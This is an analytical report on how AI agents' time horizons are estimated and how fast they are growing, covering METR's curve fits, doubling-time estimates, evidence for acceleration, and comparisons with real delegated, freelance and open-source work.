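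The same analysis tried other changes, with these results:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Adjusted for random error in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
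| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for random error in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

The adjustment for random error is the least certain of these. METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended the pattern backwards to guess what the horizon would be without noise. For the strongest models, METR could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon anywhere from zero to 60%.

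The case for a shared slope is stronger. METR fitted each curve with one task family left out, then checked how well it predicted the model's results on that family. Curves with a shared slope predicted best of all those METR tried, which suggests that one model's results are too noisy to estimate its slope reliably.

All the figures in the table are within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is right at the bottom. Since every alternative gives a shorter 50% horizon, 12 hours looks more like a high estimate than a central one. But the evidence that Opus 4.6 can do long tasks doesn't depend on the curve. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and according to Cotra the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

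### When the tasks run out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder quoted METR as saying this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR stopped giving precise estimates above that length.

The suite was close to saturation, and a saturated suite puts no upper limit on a model's horizon. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, the fit needs tasks that the model usually fails. If a model passed every task, raising *h* would always make its results more probable, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. With only a handful of failures, the fit gives a finite horizon, but one or two tasks can change it a lot. A bootstrap round can leave out the tasks the model failed and so produce a huge horizon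 estimate, which is why the upper limits become so large.

"At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and an article that reports it as "16 hours" changes its meaning. This problem affects the 80% horizon less, because for models of this period it was still only an hour or two, and the suite had many more tasks of that length. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on how the fit treats failures on easy tasks, so it can't simply become the headline figure.

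### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Each doubling of that time would then reduce a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems.

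They started from the shared-slope version of METR's curve, which had predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline could vary in steepness but never fall, and they used the same one for all 26 systems. METR had also tried splines but fitted a separate one to each model, which left too little data for each.

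Their other method used item response theory more fully. It estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the results of all the systems that had attempted it. The spline described the average difficulty at each length, and individual tasks and task families could be harder or easier than that average. Because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, the method also gave eight attempts at one task less weight than attempts at eight different tasks.

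To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each method on four groups and used it to predict the results on the fifth. Both new methods beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of, so the evidence comes mainly from the systems pooled together.

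The new curves stayed close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where they were nearly flat. In that range, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in horizon. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

This undermines statements such as "the model improved four times as much", but most of METR's findings still hold. The three methods gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest models. Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans remained a good predictor of how hard it was for AI. None of the calculations uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grow exponentially when plotted against release date.

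Nguyen and Fithian's second method also gives each system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore a good record of relative ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well, so their result doesn't test either assumption.

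The straight-line relationship holds fairly well between 30 minutes and 30 hours, but it may not hold for longer tasks. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than 40-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply when models reach that range, without a matching gain in ability. If they are much more difficult, horizons will stall even as models keep improving.

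## Estimating how fast the horizon is growing

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time. For models released up to late 2025, METR's estimates range from 89 to 196 days, depending on which years and task suite it uses.

### Fitting the line

The line has the equation

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *t*

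where *h* is a model's horizon and *t* is its release date, counted in days from any fixed date. The constant *a* sets the height of the line. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. METR uses least squares, which means choosing the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible.

Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew 3,300-fold, so it doubled 11.7 times in the 2,253 days between their releases, or once every 193 days. The fit to all the leading models of 2019 to 2025 gives 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The fit is more trustworthy because an error in one model's horizon affects it less.

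Fitting a straight line on a log scale assumes exponential growth, which Kwa and colleagues tested in 2025 against two alternatives. In a linear trend, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling is faster than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

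### How the choice of data changes the answer

METR fits the line only to models with a longer horizon than every earlier model. On the first suite, for example, Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes, but o3 had reached 94 minutes the month before, so Opus 4 doesn't count. Only 17 of the 33 models METR had measured on that suite qualified. Without this rule, the slope would partly depend on how many small, cheap models companies chose to release. But the rule favours lucky estimates. If a model's horizon comes out too high by chance, it can set a record that keeps better models off the line.

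METR also doesn't measure every model. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If an unmeasured model was the first to reach a certain horizon, the chart shows that horizon being reached later than it was.

The start date and the suite make more difference:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
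|---|---|---|---|
| Released 2019 to 2025 | First version | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Released since 2023 | First version | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Released since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Released since 2024 | First version | 109 days | 10 times |
| Released since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | Updated, with longer and harder tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

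Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on both suites. Much of that difference comes from a near standstill in 2023. On Time Horizon 1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has one of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out those eight months, so it shows faster growth.

Later start dates also leave fewer models to fit. For the whole period on the first suite, METR gave a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time. For models since 2023, the interval was 129 to 211 days on the first suite and 107 to 161 days on Time Horizon 1.1. The last range is equivalent to between fivefold and nearly elevenfold growth a year. METR gave no intervals for the fits that start in 2024.

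The new suite made growth since 2023 look faster because it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Of the models at the two ends of the trend line, the older one contributed more to the change, since the March 2023 GPT-4 lost 0.6 of a doubling and Opus 4.5 gained only 0.15. The number of doublings per year was 26% higher on the new suite. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but that figure is the reduction in the doubling time.

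At the same time, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks on both platforms. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them better. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons on both platforms. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the shift, and that most came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs.

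METR attributes the change in trend to the slightly different difficulty of the added tasks. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. METR's intervals show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so chance should produce a smaller change than the interval suggests.

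Nobody knows what the new suite would show for the whole period, because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023. It combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models and again got a doubling time of 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. This is much shorter than the long-run figure, but longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. It matches the 109 days for the same period on the first suite. The November estimate is therefore good evidence that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, but not that growth sped up again.

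The 27-hour horizon in the same update doesn't belong on the same trend line as earlier results, because it was measured on different, harder tasks. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. Going from there to 27 hours in a year would take 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months, which seems to contradict the 3.6-month figure. But Opus 4.5 might have had a shorter horizon on the harder tasks, which would mean faster doubling.

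### Whether growth has sped up

Exponential growth adds more hours every year even at a constant pace, so the question is whether the doubling time itself has become shorter.

It's reasonable to argue that growth hadn't sped up by the end of 2025. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-2's two seconds, it would have reached about three and a half hours when Opus 4.5 came out. METR's estimate was higher, at 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval started at 2 hours 50 minutes and so included the trend's value. If so, the rapid growth since 2024 was partly a recovery from a slow 2023.

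A single jump could also look like a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, except for a sudden fourfold increase halfway through a two-year period. A least-squares line through evenly spaced releases in those two years would have a doubling time of about 3.7 months, even though the horizon doubled every seven months before and after the jump.

Such a jump is plausible because reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Companies train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's few leading models provide too little data to tell whether these models brought a jump, a faster trend or both.

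Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the results of many benchmarks, including ones that are too easy for today's models or were too hard for earlier ones. It gives every model a number for capability, *C*, and every benchmark a number for difficulty, *D*. Each benchmark also has a slope, *s*, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The basic relationship is an S-shaped curve:

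expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Scores on different benchmarks can be compared through models that were tested on more than one. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 95%. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. These results put C ahead of B and B ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test. B's two scores also show how much harder the hard test is. With about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, Epoch AI had enough of these connections to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

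The index can still measure progress after a benchmark saturates, because it can draw on harder ones. But it has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and that 20-point difference can't be converted into working hours. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills, and a company can raise its model's score by training for particular benchmarks. In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. The simulated change was sudden, and a gradual one could take longer to detect.

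In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this index and three other measures for a change of pace. The other measures were the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure: a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen gradually.

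A curve that can bend will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if the bend only reflects noise. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted results that weren't used to fit it. For METR's horizons, they fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the next six months. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process through the rest of the data.

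On three of the four measures, the predictions were strong evidence for acceleration over a single straight line. The best method across those three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The same speed-up in horizons would cut the doubling time to between a third and a half of its previous length. Some of the gradually steepening curves, which also imply acceleration, did about as well on each measure, so the precise rate is uncertain.

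The result held when the researchers used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when they filled in a value for every day between records so that more frequent releases couldn't look like faster progress. The cause is harder to establish because several things changed in the same few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power on each answer, and models began writing out their reasoning.

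The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't how agents work. Epoch AI suggests companies haven't trained models much for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on skills that are harder to check.

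The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's chart. Horizons passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the doublings might have been unusually easy. But Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which avoid that problem, also start rising faster when horizons do.

Progress may since have accelerated a second time, at least at Anthropic. METR's November 2026 assessment used Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, which covers some unreleased models. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's progress on this index was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already includes the first year of reasoning models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential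 RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

A jump may account for part of this acceleration, as with the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, matched the points quite well. METR's assessment counts against a jump being the whole explanation. The graph has too few points to settle whether the slope rose to 1.6 times its earlier value or doubled, and Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence. It is also unclear whether the growth of public models' horizons has sped up in the same way, since METR's doubling time of 3.6 months isn't shorter than its estimates for models since 2024.

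### Why the slope is more certain than the level

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every point on the chart would be one doubling too high, but the doubling time would stay the same. Similarly, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% lowers every point, but METR finds very similar trends at both rates.

In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how far this protects the doubling time. The reanalysis added the uncertainty in human times, which METR's calculation leaves out, and carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

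The horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people's times, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the forecast date of any milestone by a little over four months. Random uncertainty in the human times had a smaller effect, widening the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

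Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by between 28% and 47%. The gap between those two increases is only a fifth of a doubling, and the horizon doubled about six and a half times from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, the doubling time over that period would change by only about 3%.

Errors that mainly affect one end of the line are more serious. The fitting mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March had inflated the horizon estimates of recent models the most, by up to about a third of a doubling. Removing an error of that size lengthens the estimated doubling time since GPT-4 by around 5%.

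ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the resulting bias would also mainly affect recent models. Suppose the longest tasks would take an ordinary baseliner twice as long as the times METR used. The newest models' horizons would then be up to twice as long as reported, while GPT-4's would hardly change. The extra doubling would shorten the doubling time since GPT-4 by about 13%, so real growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

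METR suspects that the listed times for most of its longest tasks are too long, which would have the opposite effect and make the horizon seem to grow faster than it does. If those times were double the true ones, the horizon would have doubled about five and a half times since GPT-4 instead of six and a half, and the doubling time would be about 18% longer. Both errors could be present and partly cancel out.

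The choice of tasks has affected the estimated doubling time more than any of the variations ErnestScribbler tried. Moving to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by 21%, and a reanalysis of human times can't show how another set of tasks would change it.

Over short periods, the growth rate is almost as uncertain as the horizon itself, so a single new model can't show that the trend has changed. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is a little under four months. But Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If o3's horizon is held fixed, the doubling time would be six or seven months at the low end of that interval and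 about two months at the high end. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because some errors affect the estimates for both models.

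## Testing whether the trend holds on real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program scores nearly all of them. Most jobs have neither, so agents' time horizons on real work could be shorter, growing more slowly, or both. Forecasts depend on which is true. If horizons on real work are shorter but double just as often, agents will reach each milestone there after a fixed delay. If they double every 7.2 months while horizons on the test suite double every 3.6, the ratio between the two will grow tenfold every two years.

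There is strong evidence that horizons are shorter on real work than on tests. The evidence on growth is thinner and partly contradictory, but most of it suggests that agents are improving at about the same rate on both.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 features that tend to make real work harder than a test, giving one point for each feature present. The features include a limited resource that the agent can use up, an unfamiliar situation, and a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

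Agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success had risen at a similar pace in the messier half of the tasks and the cleaner half.

That result dates from early 2025, and even the messier half consisted of tasks a program could score. It can't show what happens on work with ten or more of the features, because the suite had no such tasks.

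### When maintainers judge the code

Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly, but a software project's maintainers also care whether other people can read and change the code. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff found that none of the passing changes they reviewed was ready to merge into the project.

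A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

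Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

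Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. The failures became less serious over time. Claude Opus 4 didn't solve many more problems to the maintainers' satisfaction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in style and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But METR also made approval easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

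Halving a model's success rate can shorten its horizon by far more than half. The model in the earlier example has a 12-hour horizon and passes about 93% of ten-minute tasks. If maintainers rejected half of its passing work at every task length, it would succeed on fewer than half of the ten-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon would be under ten minutes.

The study is much less informative about growth. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than the test scores. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, before most of the progress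 that the current trend covers.

Newer models still often fail to meet maintainers' standards on hard problems. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in June, with criteria written by senior open-source maintainers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met those criteria on 13.4% of the hardest problems. Hyrax's headline was that 86.6% of AI-written changes fail, but that figure covers only Cognition's hardest problems, so it doesn't measure how often maintainers reject ordinary AI-written code.

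### Work that needs judgement

Deciding what is worth doing is less like METR's original tasks than writing code that others will accept is. It is also harder to improve through reinforcement learning, as Newsroom America explains, because success can be ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

METR chose its November 2026 judgement tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. The models' poor results on them show a real weakness. But a score of zero for designing useful tests of AI systems is little evidence of how fast models are improving, because a model could get much better at designing tests before it produced a useful one. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well as on coding and optimisation, where models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

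OpenAI researchers also complained about agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Few comparisons between agents and people cover long research projects. In July, METR (2026) noted that most benchmarks of AI research have no human results, or only the scores people reached after 8 or 40 hours. METR tried measuring a horizon in dollars instead of hours by having agents optimise NanoGPT, a small language model. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, it estimated a horizon between zero and $3,000. Epoch AI has also argued that the benchmarks behind METR's time horizons leave out many of the tasks and complications of research.

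### Success on delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its own researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November update. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

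OpenAI's figures rely on estimates of both success and task length. In its September post, the company said it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours work with a clear result, as tests also do. The November figures use an updated method, so they don't continue the September series.

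Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

With differences that large, a change in what people delegate can look like a change in ability. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and their success rate on each never changed. If monitoring grew from 0% to 39% of the tasks, overall success would still rise from 25% to 46%. This may have happened on a smaller scale, since OpenAI's September post showed that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August.

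People may also have given agents harder work over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's figures compare tasks of similar length, which removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

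The requirement to succeed without help also matters. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction and doesn't require a 50% success rate.

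The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentage is a share of all work, so it depends on both how capable the agents are and how willing people are to use them.

### Converting OpenAI's figures into horizons

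OpenAI's percentages imply rough time horizons. The conversion is this report's own, not OpenAI's or METR's. It uses METR's success curve, in which the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* / *t*)^*b*, and assumes that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its band (2.83 or 5.66 hours).

In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in the shorter band and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, in the longer one. Doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63, which corresponds to a slope *b* of 0.66. The 50% horizon is then

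*h* = 2.83 × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

In March the odds were 0.30 and 0.15, which gives a slope of 1.0 and a horizon of about 51 minutes. But two percentages are very little data for estimating a slope, so the table also shows what happens if the slope was the same in both months:

| Slope | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | Doubling time at 50% | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time at 80% |
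|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in March, 0.66 in October | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 1.0 in both | 51 minutes | 2 hours 43 minutes | 4.2 months | 13 minutes | 41 minutes | 4.2 months |
| 0.66 in both | 23 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.8 months | 3 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.8 months |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon in October was between two and three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public model in November. It had doubled every three to five months since March, a range that includes METR's estimate of 3.6 months. Because researchers changed what they delegated, the true growth could have been faster or slower than this.

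The 80% horizons are much less certain. Agents succeeded less than half the time in both bands, so estimating an 80% horizon requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Depending on the curve's slope, the 80% horizon either grew as fast as the 50% horizon or hardly grew at all.

Part of the gap between 2 hours and 27 may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its trial of five problems they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows its systems, a task listed at 2.2 hours might take METR's baseliners 11 to 40 hours. That range includes METR's 27-hour figure, so this difference alone could in principle explain the gap. However, OpenAI didn't specify in its description of the September method how familiar the imagined person is with the work.

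### Naam's case against the trend

Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger and growing. Naam compared 80% horizons derived from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with the horizons METR's trend would predict for the same models. METR hadn't measured those models, so the predictions were based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either real horizon.

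Naam also compared the internal figures with the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that the same method predicts for the most capable models available on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

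His explanation is that benchmark makers can only use tasks with a clear success or failure, which leaves out the messiness of real jobs. He credits METR with understanding this problem and working on it, but thinks forecasters should now use the companies' internal data instead of extrapolating from tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

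One of the three objections in Naam's addendum is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best basis for the comparison. This is a serious problem for his largest ratios. The 26.7 hours he uses for the 80% horizon in September is almost the same as the 27 hours METR measured for the *50%* horizon in November. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours. That is about 13 times Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI, not 133 times. The ratio between the two 50% horizons is about 12, so the two comparisons then roughly agree.

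Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures, and he calls on it to do so. Such a lead could explain part of the gap with the best public models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with predictions for its own models.

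The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to get an improvement that no method can achieve. METR makes sure its tasks are possible, but nobody checks this for delegated work. Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If they made up more than a fifth of tasks, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

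By a rough calculation, if 30% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 66% of the remaining tasks in the shorter band and 50% in the longer one. The 50% horizon would then be 5.7 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 20 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a predicted 80% horizon of about six and a half hours, so a fivefold gap would remain even under this generous assumption.

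Naam is therefore right that agents are much less dependable on delegated work than the test results suggest, and anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of unsupervised office work will expect too much. His argument about growth is weaker because it relies on four months of data and on the 80% horizon, which a small change in the slope can alter greatly. Over the seven months from March, success roughly doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour ones. If the agents had improved little, only a large shift towards easier work could explain those gains.

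Epoch AI looked at finished work instead of success rates. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. People chose and supervised that work, and a day's total could consist of many short tasks, so the result doesn't measure the time horizon of agents working alone. It does show that AI-assisted work can meet a real project's standards in large amounts.

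### Freelance projects and other kinds of work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

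In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence that progress isn't confined to work a program can score. The judges assess the whole result, and most of the projects aren't programming. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If success fell with project length along METR's curve with a slope of 1, the horizon would also have grown 27-fold, doubling every 2.7 months. But a single overall score can't show how success depends on length, and part of the jump may come from agents learning to handle file types they couldn't handle before. The projects also come with a written brief and a finished product to compare against, so they test little of the judgement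 that METR's November tasks require.

In July 2025, METR used several existing benchmarks to compare horizons across different kinds of work. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly one to a few hours, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

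The figures for computer use resemble those for delegated work at OpenAI, with a much lower level but similar growth. The driving result shows that similar growth isn't guaranteed.

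## Reading a release announcement

Companies usually announce a new model with a list of test scores. To tell how fast agents are improving, a reader needs scores for two models, their release dates, and some assurance that both were tested the same way. The assurance is usually the hardest of these to get.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that came out in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This test consists of turn-based computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the makers of the test published on the same day, has most of the details needed to interpret the score:

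| Question | Answer for the 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Which test? | ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, not software tasks |
| Which version? | The "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish |
| Which scaffold? | One that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions |
| How many attempts? | The best of six results, one for each level of reasoning effort |
| What did it cost? | $18,817 for the whole set of games |
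| Who ran it? | ARC Prize |
| What does the headline leave out? | A score of 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard scaffold |

Two equally good models can get different scores if the test, version, scaffold, number of attempts or budget differs. Who ran the test also matters, because a company that tests its own model can choose conditions that favor it.

### One model, two scores

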